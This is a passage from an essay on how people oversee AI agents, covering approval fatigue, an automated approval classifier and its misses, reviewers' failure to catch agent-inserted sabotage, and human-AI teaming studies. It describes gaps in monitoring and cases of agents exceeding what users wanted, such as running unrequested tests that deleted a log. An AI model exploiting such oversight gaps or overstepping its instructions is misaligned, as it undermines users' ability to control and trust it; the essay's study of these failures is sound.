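| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
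| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 5% of interruptions happened because people changed what they wanted. Far more often, people interrupted to supply something the agent lacked or correct something it got wrong, as the clinic manager does. A fuller brief or a good question might have prevented some of those interruptions. The 14% that came from people who had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves did not indicate a failure.

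Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions therefore need not mean worse work. But this doesn't show that intervening less improves results, because better models and a better product could explain both changes.

In the API data, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 200 actions would contain one or two, and the manager's message would have to arrive before those steps to stop them. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where work is unusually easy to test and review before release. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, where approving each step is less practical.

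All these figures come from one provider and date from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude assigned the labels for complexity, success and the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions to check the labels. In the checks they could make, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of human involvement are probably lower.

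Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message set off around ten actions. If interruptions were spread evenly at the February rates, they would occur in about 19% of newcomers' four-turn sessions and 31% of experienced users' four-turn sessions.

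The June study also suggests that it matters who interrupts. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those with novices ended in a success that could be verified from the record, compared with 15% of those with experts. Novices gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions, and everyone else on 5% to 7%. This is partly circular, because Claude rated people's expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. But correcting an agent does depend on knowing what is wrong, and the clinic manager could spot the problem with 11:40 without knowing how to code.

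The auto-approval figures are the most out of date. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check has replaced most approval prompts in new sessions on several subscription plans since 14 August, unless the user has chosen otherwise. People on that setting can now affect a turn before it ends mainly by interrupting the agent or answering its questions. Neither update gives a new interruption rate.

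## Approving, watching and reviewing

A person who interrupts an agent has already noticed something wrong. Developers offer approval prompts, activity logs and summaries of finished work to help people notice problems. The clinic manager could formally stay in the loop the whole time, clicking through the prompts, watching the log and looking over the booking page, and still give away the urgent appointments.

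### Approving by habit

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 engineering account, reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. It attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In August 2026, Anthropic put the acceptance rate at 97%.

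A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would accept them too. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a plan also contains more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, while few users care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

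A better test is to show people a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though accepting it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

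The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. Fatigue could explain the decline during a session, but the people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers. Even if people were three times as careful with their own systems, they would still let most such commands through. By June 2026, 62% of users had also at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

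Suppose the booking page takes 60 approval prompts and the manager spends ten seconds on each, or ten minutes in total. Fifty-nine are for steps like installing a calendar library, and one is for publishing the page. That prompt looks like all the others, and by the time it appears, she has had good reason to click "yes" dozens of times.

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode, an automated check that has since become the default for many users. It relies on a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block an action. The harness lets through actions that can do little damage, such as reading files, and passes the rest to the classifier. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the decision. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower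 second pass reconsiders what the first flagged. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, decisions go back to the user.

The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the August experiment. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which agents went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement on having no checks, but arguably worse than reading every prompt carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

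Auto mode wouldn't protect the urgent appointments, because the manager asked for a published booking page and the classifier would have no reason to block it. An approval prompt would help her only if it described the consequences in terms she knows, for example by asking whether patients may book the 11:40 slot online.

### Watching an agent work

The manager could also let the agent run and read its output as it works. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that coding agents produce 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. A minute of output therefore takes six to nine minutes to read, and after ten minutes the manager would be about an hour behind.

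A slower agent wouldn't solve the problem, for reasons engineers knew before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft whose operators had gone from controlling the process to monitoring the machine that controlled it. Designers often automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but they then leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate, including noticing when the automation fails.

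People are bad at monitoring. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Attention probably drifts because so little needs a response. That is also true of an agent's log, although the log is full of activity, so the same limit may not apply.

Bainbridge also calls the monitor's task impossible when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. The person can't check its decisions as it makes them, only judge whether they seem acceptable. Managers of automated plants used to make operators log the readings to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People can likewise approve an agent's request without noticing what it says.

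When something goes wrong, the operator has to take over, which requires skills that fade without use and knowledge of what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A manager whom the agent calls back after an hour has had no such preparation. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If the clinic's calendar stopped responding, an agent might carry on with yesterday's copy, and the page would look fine until two patients arrived for the same appointment.

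Her last irony is that the most successful systems may require the most operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene and so get almost no practice otherwise.

People who only monitor an automated process tend to lose what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition of the term is perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Without it, people tend to respond slowly or wrongly when the automation fails, which Endsley called the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

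Bainbridge argued mostly from examples and other people's studies. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and people's workload fell, but people had less situation awareness and coped worse with failures. These losses were most likely when the machine chose actions as well as analysing information, as every agent does. Some human-factors researchers doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. Where failures are rare and easy to repair, the gains may well outweigh the losses.

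There is less direct evidence about watching AI agents. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate the user, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised eight by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, carrying them out. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as refusal.

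People avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone. The rates were equal for four kinds and lower for two. The paper's text reports 14 improvements, but its table doesn't support that. The biggest gain was on harmful default settings, which 33.3% of people avoided when working alone and 80% avoided when supervising.

Supervision explains only some of the avoided traps. Tang and colleagues had picked Operator because it avoided more manipulation than the five other agents they tested, so it would have avoided some of these traps with nobody watching. Participants also escaped many traps by abandoning the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Quitting had no consequences for them in a study, but someone who needs to make a booking can't quit very often.

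Supervisors were slightly less likely to notice the manipulation itself, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and eight said they switched between its written plan and its actions, often missing something.

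But they almost always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order. Anthropic's testers clicked through a dangerous command that looked like another routine request. The two studies are too different for a firm comparison, but they suggest people do read a question if it is rare and they can see what is at stake. If so, a harness that prompts the manager once, before it opens the calendar to patients, would protect her better than one that prompts her 60 times.

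### Reviewing the result

People who delegate work usually check it at the end, when there is a lot to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system in which people oversee an agent that operates a web browser.

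In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch, correct or take over. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find the real one. Three people noticed this, but none of them got the correct total. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. The clinic's mistake is similar because the agent makes a choice without mentioning it and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

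The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the answer was wrong, people recognised this in 39% of cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so the ranking is rough. Participants' comments help explain it, as those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process seemed reasonable, but a process that seems reasonable can still contain a bad step.

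In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and tested it with 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
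| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface produced two more correct judgements out of 48, too small a difference to mean much. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster, although the confidence interval includes zero. The clearest change was that people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it. The researchers had marked each requirement as met or unmet according to the agent's own account, so an agent that wrongly reported success still got a green tick.

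The clinic manager would probably find the list of assumptions the most useful part. She would very likely object to the line "every empty slot in the calendar is free". But the researchers wrote these lists by hand, and an agent could write that line only if it recognised that it had made an assumption.

Software projects show how people review work outside the laboratory. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, which others can discuss before someone merges it into the project. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 pull requests written by coding agents in 1,391 public projects, with data up to August 2025. They classed the 20% of developers with the most experience in their project as core and the rest as peripheral.

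Developers accepted 6,819 of these pull requests, about three quarters of them without changing anything. Only 1,501 had any review comments, and bots wrote some of those. Core developers wrote more comments per pull request than peripheral ones, with medians of 3.6 and 2.0. When merging pull requests they had requested themselves, core developers ran no automatic checks on 11.2%, compared with 19.1% for peripheral developers. In one case, a peripheral developer told the agent several times that its tests were failing, then accepted the work with two checks still failing.

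None of this shows how carefully anyone read the code. A developer may study a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without comment, and a pull request may go unchanged because it was good. Cynthia and colleagues didn't measure how many faults got through. Long and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had put into their code. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the sabotage.

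### Supervising several agents

A person who doesn't have to watch one agent can run several, as more than a quarter of OpenAI's own Codex users did with five or more at once. Research on supervising robots offers a way to estimate the limit, called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how much attention it then needs. If each agent works unattended for 45 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can handle, is (45 + 15) / 15 = 4. The person could spend 15 minutes of each hour on each agent, reaching it just as it needs attention.

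That is a best case because it assumes that two agents never need her at the same time. Longer runs don't necessarily raise the limit, since they leave more to check. If the agents work for 90 minutes and each result takes 30 minutes to review, she can still run only four. If she spends 15 minutes on each result, she can run seven, but the formula doesn't distinguish efficient reviewing from careless reviewing.

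Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several AI coding sessions at once. They typically ran three at a time, and all 14 found the sessions an effort to coordinate and monitor. Some discovered that an agent had been waiting for their answer without their realizing it, and one couldn't remember what they had asked an agent to do. The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which plans how to divide the work, keeps a record of each session and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished or need help.

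In a trial, 16 developers worked on two sets of six small coding tasks, one with ParallelPilot and one without it, for up to 20 minutes per set. With it, they completed an average of 5.69 tasks instead of 4.19, and their output per minute was 63% higher. They ran an average of 3.25 agents at peak, compared with 2.31 without it. Their rating of how well they noticed when an agent had finished or needed help was 6.19 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.63 without it.

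Their sense of control hardly changed (3.94 without the tool and 4.31 with it), nor did their rating of how well their interventions redirected the agents (3.94 and 4.13), and neither difference was statistically significant. A developer who knows that an agent has stopped still doesn't know whether its code is right. Long and colleagues didn't require participants to review code systematically or measure how accurately they checked it. The 63% gain is therefore in coordination, and in a real project, review would lengthen the interaction time and offset some of that gain.

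Some participants also missed the bookkeeping the tool had taken over, because working out what each session had been doing had kept the work fresh in their minds. One spoke of "giving up my internal representation". The operators Bainbridge described lost the same thing when they stopped controlling the plant by hand.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Laws, company policies and the agents' developers all rely on a person to catch errors. That person needs sustained attention, critical judgement, knowledge of the field and a good grasp of what the agent is doing. Citing research on automation and AI, they argue that extended use of automated systems weakens all of these. Today's designs make this worse, because users have to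 oversee the agent while doing their own work, with far more material than they can read.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents by signals such as how often users disapprove. A tired reviewer may approve a doubtful plan because it reads well, when an alert one might have withheld approval. If developers count every approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next reviewers less careful, and their approvals feed into the next round of training. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether the work was right.

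Parts of this argument are supported by measurements. People in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and reviewers who used the new Magentic-UI display were more confident in wrong answers. But a decline over one session could disappear after a night's sleep, so it doesn't show a lasting loss of ability. Much of the evidence for lasting loss comes from people who use AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays, not from people who oversee agents. The feedback loop is an inference. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and cite no case of a model whose summaries became easier to skim because its reviewers were tired. A developer with records of approvals could run the test they propose, which is to track whether an agent's style changes as its users show more signs of fatigue.

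Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers still catch them, and giving people who miss them a break or more training. Anthropic's vendor did something similar once with each tester. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failure rate were artificially raised, so planted errors would have to be rare. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

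One of the three objections they answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often, which may be a sensible adaptation, though nobody has shown whether they catch more of the errors that matter.

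Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem, and several of their own proposals are tools. But they argue that a tired reviewer will read explanations no more attentively than the work itself, and that an explanation can make the reviewer trust the work more than they should. The Magentic-UI study supports them on this point, though it was small. They add that no interface can make up for too many approvals in a working day, so employers have to provide breaks, rotate the work and stop rewarding people for sheer output.

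Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at aligning models with what people want. They say that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences can't be the answer if people prefer fluent, agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which makes human feedback less able to correct mistakes. But this also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because the less training depends on human approval, the less harm a tired approver can do through it.

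## Whether working together beats handing over the task

Reviewers miss many of an agent's errors, so people might do better to take part while the agent is still working. But that takes time they could spend on other work, so the result has to improve enough to justify that time. Only a few researchers have given agents the same tasks with and without a human partner, and they mostly used models that are now one to two years old.

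### Agents with and without a partner

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a workspace where a person and an agent can edit the same document and message each other at any time. The three tasks were planning a trip, writing the section of a scientific paper that covers earlier research, and analysing a table of data. In the first experiment, GPT-4o played the user and had information that the agent lacked, such as the traveller's preferences.

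The solo agent had only the original request. The collaborative agent could also message the user or wait. Its best version decided after each change in the workspace whether to act, send a message or do nothing. Each run had a limit of 30 steps.

The table compares that version with the solo agent for two of the four models. Each cell gives the solo result first and the joint result second. Quality runs from 0 to 1 and covers only finished tasks. The last column is quality multiplied by the share of tasks finished, so an unfinished task counts as zero.

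| Task and model | Finished | Quality when finished | Quality, unfinished = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip, GPT-4o | 87% / 74% | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Trip, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% / 94% | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| Earlier research, GPT-4o | 96% / 97% | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.64 |
| Earlier research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% / 90% | 0.62 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.66 |
| Data, GPT-4o | 99% / 89% | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.39 |
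| Data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% / 95% | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.36 / 0.35 |

Finished work was better with a partner in every row, but agents with a partner usually finished fewer tasks. If unfinished tasks count as zero, having a partner improved results in three rows and slightly worsened them in the other three. The quality scores may also overstate the benefit of collaboration, because the tasks on which agents ran out of steps may have been harder. Poor teamwork explains many of the failures. In 46% of the cases that Shao and colleagues analysed, the agent ignored the user's messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished only 68% of the trip plans when it didn't first consider whether to act, send a message or wait.

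In a second experiment, 99 real users with relevant expertise or a practical need worked with the GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. They finished the work in every session because they kept going until it was done. They preferred the joint result to the solo agent's in 86% of cases for trips, 74% for data analysis and 66% for earlier research. All three confidence intervals lie above 50%, though the last only just does (53% to 79%).

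The margins are large, but the comparison's design favours collaboration. The solo agent never learned what the user wanted beyond the first request, and the users judged work they had helped to shape. The win rates also leave out the users' time. Someone who delegates planning a trip can normally read the plan and send back corrections, which might close much of the gap in a few minutes.

The people writing about earlier research knew the most about their subject but enjoyed the work least, rating the collaboration 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for data analysis. They had firm ideas about how to organise the papers and often had to guide the agent step by step. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real users. For example, some agents didn't tell users what they were doing or that they had finished.

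They also tested the objection that Thinking Machines would raise two years later, that taking turns gets in the way. They built a second version of the workspace in which the person could do nothing during the agent's turn, and had 20 professionals try both versions for each of two tasks, travel planning and data analysis. For both tasks, 70% preferred the version without turns. Travel planners rated their satisfaction 3.95 without turns and 3.55 with them, but the quality of their plans hardly differed, at 0.84 and 0.81.

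### How much of the work the person did

A joint result may be better simply because the person did part of the job. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use professional software such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, measures this directly. Its tests with people covered only one program, the code editor VSCode, and two models, GPT-5 and the open model Qwen2.5-VL. In one mode, an expert watched the agent, took over when it went wrong, and then handed control back. In the other, the agent could ask the expert to carry out an action. The easy tasks needed a single function of the program, and the harder ones combined several.

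| Model and tasks | Agent alone | Agent may ask | Expert may take over | Expert's working time in takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, easy | 55.6% | 55.6% | 100% | 16.0 seconds |
| GPT-5, harder | 26.7% | 33.3% | 73.3% | 47.5 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, easy | 38.9% | 38.9% | 100% | 20.8 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, harder | 6.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 62.4 seconds |

Takeovers helped a great deal, but letting the agents ask for help made almost no difference. They never asked on the easy tasks and asked on about one in every three to five of the harder ones. If there were 18 easy and 15 harder tasks, which would fit the percentages, each model succeeded on one more task when it could ask.

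Experts working alone, shown in the last column, needed an average of 14.8 seconds for an easy task and 83.1 seconds for a harder one across all the software in the benchmark. If the VSCode tasks were typical, an expert who took over from an agent on an easy task could have done the whole task in about the same time. On the harder tasks, the takeovers took more than half as long as doing the work by hand, not counting the time spent watching the agent. Experts can clearly complete tasks that a weak agent would have failed, but taking over may not save them any effort.

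In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft employees work on 33 unresolved issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they had already contributed to. The developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually for about an hour, and chose how much of the work to do themselves. Some gave the agent the whole issue at once, while others divided it into steps and checked each one before going on.

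Developers who worked in steps solved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue. Working in steps took more effort, averaging 11 prompts per issue instead of seven. Both success rates are rough. The paper reports 16 successes in total and assigns 18 issues to the developers who worked in steps, but 83% of 18 is about 15, which would leave only one success for everyone else.

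The developers seem to have helped by telling the agent things it couldn't have learned from the issue or the error messages, such as that the project doesn't usually set an upper limit on the version of a component. They solved 14 of 22 issues when they did this and two of seven when they didn't. Developers who also wrote some code themselves solved 11 of 14 issues, compared with five of 15 for those who wrote none, so part of the gain again came from their own work. Testing and debugging by hand made no such difference.

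The developers picked the issues and the method, so neither was randomly assigned. One developer said he handed over whole issues when they were self-contained. People may also give up sooner on issues that are going badly, and so write fewer prompts and less code. Kumar and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small group, most of whom had never used an agent before.

Working side by side also caused problems. One developer fixed part of an issue while the agent was fixing the same part, and had to reject its changes. Another was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests that nobody had asked for and deleted the log. Several waited for the agent to finish because they were afraid of getting in its way.

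### When two do worse than one

A person who improves on an agent's work may still be wasting her time if she could have done better alone. To rule that out, researchers have to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments that did so, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as a standardised difference called Hedges' g, which is roughly

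g = (joint score − score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

On average, pairs of a person and an AI did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did much better than the person alone, with an average g of 0.64. The AI usually helped the person, but it often would have done at least as well without the person's help.

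Whether combining people and AI helped or hurt depended mainly on which was better alone. Adding the AI improved the result when people were better (g = 0.46), but adding people made the result worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for several tasks. In identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%.

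In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The effect of doing so is easy to calculate. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases. The person corrects a share r of its wrong answers but replaces a share s of its right answers with wrong ones. Then

joint accuracy = a + (1 − a) × r − a × s

She improves the result only if r is more than a / (1 − a) times as large as s. If the AI is right 73% of the time, she has to be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. So as the AI gets better, she has to get much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. People who are bad at the task are probably bad at this too, which is how Vaccaro and colleagues explain the hotel review result.

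The clinic manager could meet even the stricter requirement when judging how the agent handled the 11:40 appointment. She would nearly always object if she saw that the agent had opened it, and she would have no reason to object to a page that kept it free. She would be much less reliable at judging the page's code.

Pairing lowered performance on tasks that required choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) but seemed to raise it on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or a picture (g = 0.19). Work with agents mostly involves creating things, so the overall average probably understates how well pairs do at it. But only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, and the confidence interval for the gain includes zero.

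Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's answer to people and showing them how confident it was, made no measurable difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the work instead, so that each side does only what it does better. Only three experiments had tried this with a fixed division. The average gain was 0.22, but there were too few results to rule out chance.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in their reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They point out that participants typically had a single session with about 30 cases, no practice, and no chance to find out whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn when to trust the AI. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer.

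Results tended to be better with this feedback (an estimated g of 0.12, compared with −0.17 without it), though both intervals include zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a clear loss without feedback (−0.31) and a likely gain with it (0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48). No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

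If feedback does matter, people who use agents every day could do better than these participants, provided they find out how the work turned out. A programmer whose tests fail learns within minutes that the agent was wrong. But the clinic manager sees the problem only on Monday, when a sick patient can't get an appointment, and she may not connect it with something she approved the week before.

Another way to benefit from both people and AI is to have them work separately and combine their answers at the end. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined the diagnoses of people and AI models were more accurate than either people or models alone, because the two make different kinds of errors. This method works for diagnoses because a program can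 count and weigh them, but it doesn't work for booking pages, which can't be averaged.

### The case for handing over

All these comparisons measure whether a person improves the result of a given task, but in the hour that person spends on one task, they could have handed over several.

Suppose she can either work with an agent for an hour on one task, with a 90% chance of a good result, or give 15 minutes each to four delegated tasks, with a 70% chance for each. Working together produces 0.9 good results an hour on average and 0.1 bad ones. Delegation produces 2.8 good results and 1.2 bad ones. If a good result is worth v and a bad one does damage L, delegation is better when

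2.8v − 1.2L > 0.9v − 0.1L

which means that L must be less than about 1.7 times v. So she should delegate when a bad result merely wastes some computing time, even though each single task would turn out better if she took part. She shouldn't if a bad result costs twice what a good one is worth. Studies that give the solo agent no human time at all, such as *Collaborative Gym* and *ProSoftArena*, can't settle this choice.

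OpenAI's experiment with a product that contains no handwritten code follows this reasoning. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth as long as writing the code by hand would have. His team merged an average of 3.5 changes per engineer per day. People could review the changes but didn't have to, and agents did most of the reviewing. He thinks that when agents produce far more than people can read, corrections take little effort, while waiting holds up a lot of work. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a project with less output.

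But for a while, the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor code that the agents had copied from one another's work. It then wrote down its standards as rules and had agents look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person could check in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't yet know whether a program built this way will keep a coherent design over several years. The one-tenth figure is the team's own estimate, and no second team wrote the same product by hand for comparison.

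Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, went further in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, setting 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler from scratch in early 2026. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. Each copy ran in a loop that gave it a new task as soon as it finished the last, and the copies claimed tasks by writing files to avoid duplicating work. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

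Close supervision would have defeated the purpose of handing over the work. Spending just 15 minutes on each session would have taken Carlini 500 hours, more than the 336 hours in two weeks. At $100 an hour, his time would have cost $50,000, two and a half times as much as the model. Carlini says the actual bill was a fraction of what writing the compiler himself would have cost.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He warns that the agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests aren't nearly perfect. When the copies began breaking old features as they added new ones, he had every change tested automatically. When they tried to compile Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the new one, so that each copy could look for bugs in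 a different place. He was out of the loop during a session, but between sessions he made decisions that the whole project depended on.

The compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried and failed to fix several of these weaknesses. Willison (2026) summarises a review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, and concluded that design and stewardship matter more once agents can do the implementation. Carlini, who used to test companies' software for security holes, worries that programmers will see all the tests pass and release code that nobody has personally checked.

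By October 2026, an agent could work without a person even on problems that had defeated specialists for decades. The problem 3-SAT asks whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time every method needs grows exponentially with n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted this with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, and Anthropic published the result with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

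In this case, a human partner could have added little, because the goal was fixed and nothing relevant was hidden, as in Thinking Machines' example of chess. People had still chosen the question and stated it precisely more than 25 years earlier. They may also have gained less from the answer than they would have by finding it themselves. Hexagon, the site where Anthropic posted the paper, labels the paper's text as mainly AI-generated and as understood by humans in "some parts".

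### Open goals, private knowledge and automatic checks

Most of these results could be explained if human participation helps when the goal is open-ended or the person knows something the agent can't find out, and adds little when a program can check whether the work has succeeded. The compiler and the 3-SAT proof had automatic checks, and agents produced both largely by themselves. Travellers' preferences are private, and trip planning had the highest win rate in *Collaborative Gym*. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. METR's latest tests showed a similar gap.

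Other results don't fit so well. The users who wrote about earlier research had much private knowledge and firm opinions, yet they had the lowest win rate of the three groups. They had to explain what they wanted step by step to an agent that often missed their messages. Private knowledge evidently helps only if the agent can take it in and use it. Newer models are probably better at this, but nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

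*ProSoftArena* is a clearer exception. Its tasks came with full instructions, and a program checked every result, so by this explanation the expert should have added little. But takeovers raised success on the harder tasks by 47 points for GPT-5 and by 60 points for the weaker Qwen model, because the expert was better at using the software. This matches the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues that the AI's ability relative to the person's makes the biggest difference, and it means that some of the gains from a person taking part will disappear as agents improve.

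People also contribute by encouraging an agent to continue after it fails, which doesn't depend on private knowledge or skill. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open. Its first 650 ideas failed. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 other agents, which checked one another's work. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". He added no mathematics, but without him the work might have ended after the first attempt.

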